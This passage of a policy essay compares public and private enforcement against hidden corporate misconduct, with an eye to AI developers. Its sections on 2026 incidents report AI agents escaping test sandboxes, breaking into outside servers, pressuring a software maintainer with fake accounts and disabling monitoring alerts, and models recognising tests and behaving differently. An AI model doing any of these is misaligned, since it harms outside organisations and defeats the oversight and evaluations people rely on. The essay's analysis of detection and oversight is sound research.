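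Landes and Posner observe that most rules forbid some conduct that the legislature never meant to forbid. Public officials can leave such cases alone, as building inspectors do when they overlook breaches of code provisions that would otherwise stop new construction. A private enforcer, however, sues whenever it expects a profit. If a law gave developers two weeks to report a safety incident and let anyone sue for a fixed penalty, a private enforcer could collect as much for a harmless report filed one day late as for a serious concealment, and the late report would be much easier to prove.

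In competition law, Wouter Wils, a European Commission official, combined these arguments in *Should Private Antitrust Enforcement Be Encouraged in Europe?* (2003). He argued that public enforcement is inherently superior because private motives diverge from the public interest, private litigation is costly, and authorities have better investigative powers and sanctions. An authority can search offices without warning and offer leniency to a cartel member that confesses. A plaintiff can do neither, and the defendant already knows it is under scrutiny by the time discovery begins.

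The penalty needed to deter misconduct depends on how likely violators are to be punished. If a cartel has a 15% chance of punishment, the penalty has to be nearly seven times its gain to make the cartel unprofitable on average. Single damages fall far short of that, and treble damages suffice only if the chance of punishment is at least one in three. A fine can in principle be any multiple of the gain, though EU law caps fines. Prison can deter managers even when their company cannot pay.

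Wils concluded that private suits were not needed even as a supplement to public enforcement. In later work he argued that private suits should compensate victims and authorities should handle deterrence. His original conclusion seems too strong for the United States, where discovery is broad and specialist law firms can afford long cases. He also compared what authorities are allowed to do with what plaintiffs actually do, but a power to search offices does little to deter misconduct if the authority rarely uses it.

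### Small budgets, ignorance, politics and delay

Critics of public enforcement often say that agencies have too little money to find hidden violations. Landes and Posner replied that legislatures may keep budgets small on purpose. They pointed to the U.S. tax authority, which repeatedly told Congress that extra enforcement would bring in far more than it cost, yet failed to get the money. A private company would have expanded enforcement until the last dollar spent brought in only a dollar of tax. If that would be too much enforcement, a tight budget usefully limits it. Landes and Posner called this part of their work highly tentative. Their argument is also much less reassuring where violations do very great harm, because Polinsky's results then imply a need for more enforcement than profit alone would support.

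Officials also tend to know less about AI than the people they regulate. Shavell accepts that regulators lack knowledge, which is one reason he recommends using liability alongside regulation. Defenders of regulation can add that an authority doesn't need to build a frontier model to compare a published safety report with an internal log. It would still need experts to judge whether a test was well designed, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

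The objection that politicians can steer public enforcement is harder to answer when the government depends on the developer. Kovacic argues that political control is partly an advantage, because a legislature can restrain public prosecutors more completely than private litigants when they stray from what the public considers sound enforcement. But the same control would let a government protect a favoured developer. Having several authorities reduces this danger, because a state attorney general or the European Commission can investigate a developer that the US federal government would prefer to leave alone, provided they have jurisdiction and can obtain the evidence.

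Delay may be the most serious practical objection to public enforcement. The European Commission opened its formal investigation of Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the final appeal ended in 2024. A frontier developer could replace its model many times in fourteen years. Private suits can also take years, so delay is a weak reason to prefer them. Authorities move faster when the law sets a deadline, as it does for mergers, where the European Commission normally has 25 working days to reach a first decision. Under an approval system, delay would burden the developer, which could not release the model until the authority had decided.

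## Who notices hidden misconduct first

Nobody can count the violations that stay hidden, so researchers have tried to estimate the chance of detection from those that came to light. Most of their data concern cartels.

### How many cartels authorities catch

Using 184 convictions from 1961 to 1988, Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US federal authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, arrived at 12.9% to 13.3% for the European Commission, using 86 convictions from 1969 to 2007.

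Both estimates come from how long the convicted cartels lasted. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) sets out the method step by step. The method assumes that new cartels form at random and that every existing cartel has the same chance of ending in any year. That chance is then roughly one divided by the average lifetime, so if convicted cartels lasted six and a half years on average, about 15% ended each year. The method also assumes that a cartel ends only when an authority detects it, which makes 15% the yearly chance of detection. The paper's estimate for cartels that came to light in Spain between 2011 and 2018 was 10.7%.

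But cartels also fall apart by themselves, because a member cheats or the market changes. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, showed that the lifetimes of convicted cartels cannot separate the two causes. Suppose that 15% of cartels end each year for one reason or the other. In Harrington and Wei's simplest model, every row of this table would produce the same data on how long convicted cartels lasted:

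| Annual chance that an authority catches the cartel | Annual chance that it collapses by itself | Share of cartels that authorities ever catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% |

(The table assumes that all cartels are alike, and that an authority is as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other year.)

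The 15% is therefore an upper limit on the annual chance of detection, and it can't be used to infer how many cartels escape. Many writers have treated it as the chance itself, and Harrington and Wei admit that one of them had done so. Others have read it as the share of cartels that authorities ever catch, which confuses a yearly chance with a lifetime one. An authority with a true 15% chance of catching a cartel each year would catch 62% of the cartels that would otherwise have lasted six years.

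Convicted cartels may also be unrepresentative. Cartels that collapse quickly often escape detection, so convictions over-represent stable cartels, but they also over-represent cartels that are easy to catch, which tend to be short-lived. Harrington and Wei allowed for both effects and estimated a 17% annual chance that a cartel collapses or is discovered. This bias seems to be a smaller problem than the difficulty of telling collapse from detection.

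*A Tip of the Iceberg* (2013) estimates that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the companies that form cartels. It adapts a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in the next catch. If they marked 100 fish and a fifth of the next catch has marks, the lake holds about 500. Similarly, companies convicted over one cartel return to their markets, and some are later caught in another. However, the data don't include companies that have never been caught.

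Officials have also had to guess at how many cartels are detected. *Comparative Deterrence from Private Enforcement and Criminal Enforcement* (Lande and Davis, 2011) reports that Douglas Ginsburg, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1986, thought enforcers detected no more than 10% of them.

None of these figures covers misconduct by a single company, which may be harder to detect. A cartel involves several companies, and any of them can confess. *Triggering Inspections* (2008) attributes roughly two-thirds of the European Commission's then-recent cartel charges to leniency applications from cartel members. A developer that secretly degrades a competitor's product or hides a failed test has no outside partner that could report it.

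### Violations that private lawyers uncovered

The detection estimates are based on convictions, regardless of who noticed the cartel first. Robert Lande and Joshua Davis, two American law professors, studied successful private suits instead. They published a study of forty cases in 2008 and added twenty more in *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Davis and Lande 2013).

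They looked for suits that had ended since 1990 and had brought the plaintiffs at least $50 million in cash, though five of the later twenty brought in somewhat less. They left out suits that failed. Together the sixty cases recovered between $33.8 billion and $35.8 billion in 2011 dollars, nearly all of it through settlements. Davis and Lande warn that the sample is not representative. It can show that private lawyers sometimes find violations first, but not how often. (The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, paid for the research.)

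In the first study, the professors found that private lawyers uncovered the violation in 15 of 40 cases, which produced almost half of the money. The second study reports no earlier government action in ten of 20 cases, though its table lists only nine. Those cases produced about 11% of the money. Across both studies, private lawyers were first in about 25 of 60 cases, and those cases produced roughly a third of the total money.

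Much of that third comes from one case, about a vitamin cartel, worth $3.9 billion to $5.3 billion, and it isn't clear who noticed the cartel first. Federal investigators heard about it in late 1996 from people at Archer Daniels Midland who were helping them investigate a citric acid cartel. A private law firm found its first evidence in February 1997. The next month the FBI interviewed the head of vitamins at Roche, who denied everything, and the Justice Department apparently stopped pursuing the matter. The law firm brought the Department more evidence late that year. Class actions in early 1998 prompted an internal inquiry at Roche, which offered the government full cooperation in March 1999. If the authorities are credited with the discovery, private discoveries account for about a sixth of the money in the sixty cases instead of a third.

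Three Justice Department officials, Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, claimed the credit, saying the Department had not followed private lawyers' lead on vitamins or on an explosives cartel that Davis and Lande also credited to a private suit. Davis and Lande replied that they had never denied the Department an important role, and that the officials had offered no evidence of an explosives investigation before the private suit began in 1992. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes because the government keeps its investigation files confidential.

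The officials objected more broadly to Davis and Lande's claim that the first forty private cases probably deterred more misconduct than the Department's entire cartel programme. They said plaintiffs often collect damages after the Department has done the investigating. Davis and Lande agree that plaintiffs and the Department should share the credit, and they count ten of the forty cases as follow-on suits to Department cases. The officials also thought the comparison undervalued the fear of prison. Davis and Lande had treated a year in prison as equivalent to a $6 million fine, and they calculate that the figure would have to exceed $43 million to reverse their result.

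The officials' count of cartels is more direct evidence of who notices secret agreements. They found thirteen recoveries from cartels among the first forty cases, and said the professors credited private lawyers with uncovering only two. This count probably covers only cartels the Department prosecuted, which would favour the Department. It seems to leave out collusion among NASDAQ dealers, who paid about $1 billion in private settlements. In the second study, four of the ten cases about price-fixing and similar agreements had no earlier government action.

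Many of the other private discoveries involved conduct that was easier to see. Seven of the 15 in the first study concerned prescription drugs, an industry where patent disputes leave a public record.

The older cases may be a poor guide to the present because the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision required plaintiffs to provide more factual detail at the start of a suit. The officials expected this change to make private lawyers depend more on the Department, and Davis and Lande concede that this "may well be true".

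Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, criticized the studies on different grounds. He argued that legal and administrative costs often use up what consumers win, and that the companies that collect damages have often passed the overcharge on to their own customers. Davis and Lande answered that victims probably received 70% to 82% of the settlements. Lawyers' fees averaged 14% to 26% in the 45 cases where they could find them, and administration cost about 4% in a separate set of 32 cases. Davis and Lande also objected that Crane's evidence on passing on was a single hypothetical. The dispute matters much less for detection than for compensation, because a cartel member pays the same amount whoever receives it.

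In Europe, private claims over cartels mostly follow a decision by the European Commission or a national authority. The rules encourage claimants to wait for one. Under a 2014 directive, a national authority's final decision proves the violation in that country's courts. A claimant without such a decision has to prove the violation, under rules on disclosure, damages and costs that are less generous to claimants than America's. Surveys of European competition cases can include many contract disputes in which one party pleads competition law to escape its obligations, so their counts of stand-alone suits are weak evidence of who discovers hidden violations. In the United States, Davis and Lande cite an older study which found that no more than 20% of private antitrust suits followed a Justice Department case.

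### How much a second detector adds

A stand-alone suit can raise the chance that someone detects a violation, while a follow-on suit can only raise the amount a violator pays once caught. García-Verdugo and colleagues put the minimum penalty needed for deterrence at the annual gain divided by the annual chance of detection, so a stand-alone suit that raises this chance also lowers the penalty needed.

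Suppose a public regulator has a 15% chance of detecting a company's violation each year, and private parties have an independent 10% chance. The company escapes only if both miss the violation, so the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%. If private suits only follow the regulator's findings, the chance stays at 15%.

| Who can detect the violation | Annual chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 100 |
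| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority (15%), with follow-on suits only | 15% | 667 |
| Authority (15%) and independent private parties (10%) | 23.5% | 426 |
| The same, but half of the private discoveries duplicate the authority's | 20% | 500 |
| Authority (15%) and private parties who can see very little (1%) | 15.9% | 631 |
| Weak authority (5%), with follow-on suits only | 5% | 2,000 |
| Weak authority (5%) and independent private parties (10%) | 14.5% | 690 |

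The 10% figure is invented, and the 15% is probably too high. Private and public detection are probably not independent either, because private lawyers and officials read the same newspapers and hear from the same unhappy customers. For misconduct inside an AI developer that no outsider can see, the row with a 1% chance of private detection may be the most realistic. In that row, private suits hardly change the required penalty.

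Private detection adds most when the public regulator is weak. Lancieri argues that large companies can wait for a period of lax enforcement, citing US wireless companies, which needed ten years and three attempts under different administrations to merge from four into three. If lax enforcement cut the regulator's chance of detecting misconduct from 15% to 5%, independent private parties would keep the overall chance of detection near its old level.

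Follow-on suits can still deter misconduct by increasing the total penalty. A company that expects a fine of 400 and damages of 300 faces a total of 700, which is enough to deter it even at a 15% chance of detection. With independent private detection, the penalty of 426 is enough only if the company pays that much regardless of who finds the violation. A plaintiff who wins treble damages for its own losses might collect far less unless an authority or other victims join in.

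### Volkswagen and RealPage

In two cases involving hidden software features, those who first noticed the features had neither a regulator's powers nor a claim for damages.

Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States in 2008 with software that reduced pollution during official tests and allowed far more of it on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the work, hoping to show that American diesels were clean. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed in a laboratory. On the road, one gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times.

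The researchers noticed a strange effect but did not suspect deliberate cheating. Their 2014 report did not name the makes of the cars, so owners had little chance of learning that they might have a claim. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software fix, but the California regulator retested them and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. Owners sued within days of the public announcement, so their suits played no part in the discovery, though they added a great deal to what Volkswagen paid. A settlement of up to $14.7 billion with the owners and the government followed in 2016.

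RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the software used private data from competing landlords and might be pushing up rents. Tenants filed the first class action within days. The Justice Department and eight states sued 22 months later, in August 2024, alleging that landlords had shared confidential data through RealPage and used it to align their rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 the Department proposed a settlement that included no admission of wrongdoing.

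Private lawyers were much faster than the government here, but they too learned about the conduct from journalists. RealPage was also less secretive than Volkswagen. It advertised the software's effect on landlords' income, and one of its executives had publicly credited the software with helping to raise rents. The Justice Department could have noticed earlier, when it reviewed RealPage's purchase of a competing rent-setting program in 2017 and let the deal go ahead.

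The NASDAQ case began similarly. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, saw in ordinary price data that dealers almost never quoted certain fractions of a dollar for popular stocks. Private suits followed within days of the first newspaper reports, and the government's investigation came later. The prospect of damages seems to make lawyers act quickly on a published discovery, but it did not fund the discovery itself in any of these three cases.

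### How the 2026 AI incidents came to light

In 2026 several AI models broke into outside computer systems. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general later investigated OpenAI and sued. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes what emerged after the hack, including access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

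Anthropic described its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, described another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). CNN reported Meta's incident, and The Indian Express reported Google's.

| Developer | What its model did | How the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
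| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI announced it on July 21 |
| OpenAI | Bypassed security controls or harmed outside websites and services | OpenAI said on September 30 that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations |
| Anthropic | Broke into real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic disclosed them between July 30 and September 9 |
| Anthropic | Sent malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer | The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test, reported it |
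| Meta | Entered another company's system during a test | Press reports in August, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems during tests | Press reports in September, which Google confirmed |

No lawsuit revealed any of these incidents. The only public body in the table saw the attack because it was running the test itself. Most of the information came from the developers.

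The table shows who told the public, which is not always who noticed first. Hugging Face could have seen the intrusion in its own server logs before OpenAI announced anything, and reporters may have had the Meta and Google stories before asking the companies to confirm them. The 100 notices suggest that OpenAI's records showed intrusions that at least some of the recipients had missed.

Six rows about four developers, all from a few months of one year, are a very small sample. Like the convicted cartels, they are also a selected sample, because a developer that found an intrusion and kept quiet would not be in the table. Developers have good reason to disclose a break-in, since it leaves traces on someone else's computers and the victim may find out anyway. After July, both regulators and reporters were also looking for more cases. These break-ins were accidents during tests, which managers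 can admit more easily than a scheme of their own. A failed drug-dose test leaves no trace outside the developer, so the table gives little reason to expect that developers would disclose one voluntarily.

Developers may also miss misconduct by their own systems. According to California's complaint, as the Associated Press reports it, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

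### Why recognizable tests weaken outside testing

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, it tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When the readings matched the standard laboratory procedure, the car switched to its clean mode. A regulator would have got the same false result however carefully it repeated that procedure.

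An AI model can pick up similar cues from the text it receives, such as an oddly tidy story or a made-up company name. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they had become safer or behaved well because they recognized the test.

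Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and investigators could find the code. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, in which case the test results mislead the developer too. A dishonest developer could also train the behaviour in deliberately. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, because the behaviour is spread across the model's weights instead of written in specific lines of code.

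A statistical test needs many more tasks if the AI recognizes even some of them as tests. In the earlier example of the biased coding assistant, a customer needed about 1,700 test tasks per host to detect a gap of 4 percentage points. If the assistant recognizes nine in ten test tasks and treats both hosts equally on those, the measured gap shrinks to 0.4 points and the customer needs about 160,000 tasks per host.

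Road tests caught Volkswagen because the software did not detect ordinary driving as a test. The closest equivalent for an AI model is ordinary work. Customers have an advantage over researchers and government testers who rely on artificial scenarios, because a business can compare the results of its own real requests. But customers can count only the errors they can check, and a hospital that could check every dose would have little need for the model. An authority could send realistic requests through ordinary customer accounts, or it could study the developer's records of real use if it has the legal power to demand them.

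## Who can get the evidence out of the company

A customer that has measured a gap in a coding assistant's answers can't prove why it exists. The developer holds the proof, mostly in three kinds of record. Internal messages show who made a decision and why. Test logs show what the company knew before it released a model. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, let an expert rerun the model and check how it behaves.

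Plaintiffs and authorities both have legal tools for getting a company's internal records. An authority can demand documents just to find out whether anything is wrong, but a plaintiff has to persuade a judge first.

### Five tools

| Tool | What must happen first | What it reaches | Who does the searching | Cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US discovery | A complaint that survives a motion to dismiss | Relevant documents, sworn testimony, tests of software | The company and its lawyers | Court sanctions, in extreme cases losing the suit |
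| Disclosure under the EU Damages Directive | A plausible claim and a court order | Specified documents or narrow categories of them | The company and its lawyers | Penalties under national law |
| Subpoena from the FTC or a state attorney general | An investigation | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | The company and its lawyers | A court order, then contempt of court |
| European Commission competition inspection | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | Business records, including those on servers and phones | Officials | Fines up to 1% of turnover |
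| European Commission's powers under the AI Act | A formal request | Documentation, other information, access to the model | The company for documents, officials or their experts for the model | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In American lawsuits, discovery usually begins after the judge refuses to dismiss the complaint. Each side then requests documents from the other, and the company's own staff and lawyers search for those requested from it. The plaintiff's lawyers also question employees under oath. The federal rules let a party test electronic material as well as read it, so a judge could order a developer to let an expert run a retired model. Requests must be proportionate to what is at stake. The company can also withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, which gives managers a reason to copy a lawyer into sensitive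 conversations.

The Damages Directive, the EU's 2014 law on competition damages claims, gives claimants less access to evidence than American plaintiffs have. The claimant must set out whatever facts it can reasonably obtain, and the judge may then order the company to disclose particular documents or categories, described as narrowly as possible. An American plaintiff could ask for everything about the hospital model's medical accuracy, while a European one would do better to name the dosing test, which it may not know exists. The EU's Court of Justice eased this limit a little in a 2022 case about a cartel of truck makers, when it held that judges can order a company to compile new documents from data it already has. A claimant might therefore ask for a table of test results that the developer never drew up.

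An American agency can issue a subpoena without a complaint. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency like the FTC may investigate simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. If the company objects, the agency has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Another weakness, shared with discovery, is that the company searches its own files. In European competition inspections, officials arrive without warning, search the files themselves and copy what they find.

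The EU's AI Act adds powers designed for AI models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document their evaluations and the results. The Commission's AI Office can demand these documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

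It is less certain whether the AI Office can use these powers well. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. They also think splitting enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay intervention. The Act was written for models that change little after release, but agents can act for long periods and adapt, so occasional checks may miss what matters. The powers also don't directly help a harmed customer, because the AI Office must keep what it learns confidential.

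### The facts a plaintiff needs before discovery

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the 2007 Supreme Court decision that raised the standard for complaints in American courts, concerned a suspected secret agreement. Telephone subscribers inferred a conspiracy because the big regional telephone companies stayed out of each other's territories and resisted new competitors in similar ways. The Court, by seven votes to two, ordered the case dismissed because each company might have done the same things on its own. A complaint has to contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough.

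The majority worried that companies settle even weak cases to avoid the high cost of discovery. Justice Stevens replied in dissent that conspirators hold most of the evidence of a conspiracy. He thought a judge could manage the costs by limiting the first phase of discovery to whether an agreement existed, as the subscribers had offered.

The disagreement depends on how many complaints with thin facts are true, and on whether a less expensive first phase could identify them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 such complaints, full discovery costs the two sides $8 million per case, and each real violation it exposes would otherwise have done another $60 million of harm. Full discovery in all 100 cases would cost $800 million, so it would be worthwhile only if at least 14 of the complaints were well founded. But if a first phase costing $500,000 per case could reliably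 identify the well-founded ones, a single real violation would just about justify the cost. The Court's rule makes most sense if few thin complaints are true, but concealment weakens that assumption because it makes true complaints thin.

The customer who noticed that several AI developers had withdrawn their discounts in the same week would probably lose at once under *Twombly*, unless the complaint could add something like a meeting between the sales chiefs shortly beforehand. A complaint about text-message prices survived in 2010 with facts of this kind. The four largest US carriers had met in a trade association, then changed their pricing structures all at once and raised prices by a third while their costs were falling. Judge Richard Posner, who had co-written the 1974 paper on private enforcement, wrote the opinion letting the case proceed. Discovery produced an email in which a T-Mobile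 executive called the price increases collusive, but Posner ruled for the carriers in 2015 because there was still no proof that they had agreed.

A patient harmed by the hospital model could bring a suit more easily. The wrong dose is visible, so the patient can plausibly allege a defect without knowing about the failed test, and then ask for the test logs. If the patient alleged fraud instead, the federal rules would require details of the deception at the outset. A sensible plaintiff therefore sues over the visible harm and hopes to find evidence of the hidden misconduct through discovery.

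### The interception of Snapchat's traffic

In *Klein v. Meta*, discovery exposed something the plaintiffs had not sued over. Users and advertisers sued Facebook (now Meta) in 2020. They relied on the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization and on California law, according to Zelle LLP's *Judge Donato Excludes Expert Opinion Testimony, Denies Class Certification* (2025). The users said that Facebook had become a monopoly by misrepresenting its privacy practices. The advertisers claimed $67.8 billion and, according to Courthouse News, based their case on a deal with Google as well as deception about privacy.

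Judge James Donato doubted the advertisers' definition of the market but thought the question needed evidence. Law Street Media's *Advertiser Plaintiffs Prevail Over Meta's Dismissal Bid in Advertising Antitrust Case* reports that the advertisers' claims survived. Their lawyers could then read Facebook's internal email.

In March 2024 the court unsealed filings about a secret programme called Project Ghostbusters. Gizmodo's *Project Ghostbusters* reports that in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg complained to three executives that Facebook had no figures on Snapchat, a rival app, because its traffic was encrypted. He told them to find a way to get some. Facebook already owned Onavo, which offered a virtual private network. Such services send a phone's internet traffic through the provider's servers, and people usually install them for privacy. According to the filings, Facebook built software that made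 a user's phone trust Facebook's server in place of Snapchat's, which let it decrypt data about how people used Snapchat. It later did the same with YouTube and Amazon.

Senior executives and about 41 lawyers worked on the project, and in 2019 someone emailed Zuckerberg to ask whether the decryption should stop. With that many lawyers involved, a company can try to claim privilege over much of the paperwork, but the plaintiffs still got enough of it.

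Meta called the claims baseless and irrelevant to the case, and said there was nothing new in them. Journalists had indeed reported on Onavo years earlier, and in 2023 an Australian court ordered two Facebook subsidiaries to pay A$20 million for misleading the public in a case brought by the country's consumer authority. But *How did Facebook intercept their competitor's encrypted mobile app traffic?* (2024), a technical investigation, treats the decryption as a new revelation. Its author went back to archived copies of the Android app, which had more than ten million installations, and found the code that asked users to install Facebook's security certificate. (It is unclear whether Facebook intercepted traffic from all of them or only some.)

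Part of the evidence had therefore been on people's phones for years, but outsiders learned where to look only from a court filing. A frontier developer usually keeps its model on its own servers, so outside researchers would have no old copy to examine.

The lawyers seem to have found this evidence incidentally. The technical investigation quotes a reader who pointed out that they were working on an antitrust case when they came across evidence of a possible breach of the federal Wiretap Act. The plaintiffs used the evidence to argue that Facebook had harmed competition in advertising, but it hasn't won anybody damages so far.

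The users lost over how their injury was calculated. Their economist, Nicholas Economides, argued that in a competitive market Facebook would have paid users about $5 a month for their data. PYMNTS puts the resulting claim at about $240 each, or four years of payments. Donato excluded this testimony in January 2025 and refused to certify a class. He granted Meta summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 29 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). In passages quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that the economist's proposed trial testimony was effectively the same as before. The users have appealed. Law360 reported their opening arguments in February 2026, and Meta has since defended the ruling. The advertisers' case was still pending in autumn 2025, and Donato had not yet decided whether it could proceed as a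 class action.

The FTC also failed in its own monopoly case against Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) reports that another judge ruled for the company on 18 November 2025, finding that the agency had not proved an illegal monopoly in social networking. Revealing emails can settle what a company did and why, but they help much less in proving the shape of the market and the size of the loss, which the parties must also do.

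Discovery was also slow. Zuckerberg sent his email in June 2016, the plaintiffs sued four and a half years later, and the email became public in March 2024.

### California's subpoena to OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, moved faster after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, an intrusion that OpenAI says it learned about from Hugging Face. Duball reports that Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September. At the end of that month, he served an investigative subpoena for details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks later.

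In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms.

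If that is right, the subpoena produced a number and very little to explain it. The listed material includes no internal messages or test logs. But the complaint gives only one side, and companies often negotiate how much a subpoena covers. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some details, for instance if they described unfixed security flaws.

In the suit, Bonta says that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers the community. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

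Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, according to the Associated Press. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person misled as a separate violation.

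OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said that since the Hugging Face incident the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organizations, and strengthened its safeguards. He said it had also engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

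The suit gives Bonta a second way to get evidence, because he can now use ordinary discovery, question engineers under oath and ask a judge to rule on each refusal. He had enough to file because OpenAI had announced the first incident and told him how many others there were. An attorney general investigating a failed dosing test that nobody had disclosed might not know what to ask for.

Outside experts also depended on what OpenAI chose to share. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company fired three safety employees for allegedly giving confidential information to independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the contact for Redwood Research and METR, two groups that were helping to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Whether or not the firings were justified, they probably make other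 employees more careful about what they tell outsiders, and may make powers to compel evidence more necessary.

### The FTC's inquiry

The federal government has started to use such powers too. According to CBS News, in the summer the FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, which it confirmed on 30 September (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

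Most of what is known about the contents of the FTC's demands comes from an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing material. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations. Asking for marketing material together with incident records makes sense in a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers wrote down. This is probably the most useful comparison for a hidden safety failure.

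The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that developers must immediately report and remedy incidents. He is therefore helping to run the government's AI policy while investigating the companies it concerns. That seems to make the FTC's inquiry tougher at the moment, but a different policy could make it gentler.

### Pirated books and a pricing algorithm

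*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, shows discovery getting evidence out of a frontier developer. Three authors sued in August 2024 over a publicly known training dataset that contained pirated books. Discovery revealed that Anthropic had also downloaded a much larger collection, at least seven million pirated copies, from two other online libraries. No user of its models could have seen these downloads. In June 2025 the judge held that training on books was lawful fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

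The authors had two advantages that an antitrust plaintiff would lack. Copyright law sets damages per work, so they didn't need an economist to model a more competitive market. Their first piece of evidence was also already public, so they could put specific facts in the complaint before discovery began. As in *Klein*, discovery expanded on a modest lead that the plaintiffs needed to have first.

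The FTC could read Amazon's internal documents before it sued the company. It opened its investigation in 2019 and filed the suit, together with 17 states, in September 2023. The FTC alleges that Amazon used a secret pricing algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to predict when other online stores would follow a price increase, and that it raised those prices and kept them high once the other stores had followed. The FTC says this cost American households more than $1 billion. Amazon says that the project was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, that it didn't work as intended, and that the company scrapped it years ago.

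Shoppers would have seen only that several stores charged the same price, so a complaint from them would have looked much like the one in *Twombly*. The authority's power to ask questions first therefore mattered more here than the quality of its lawyers. An AI developer that used a model to set its prices could be equally opaque to customers.

### When the company deletes the evidence

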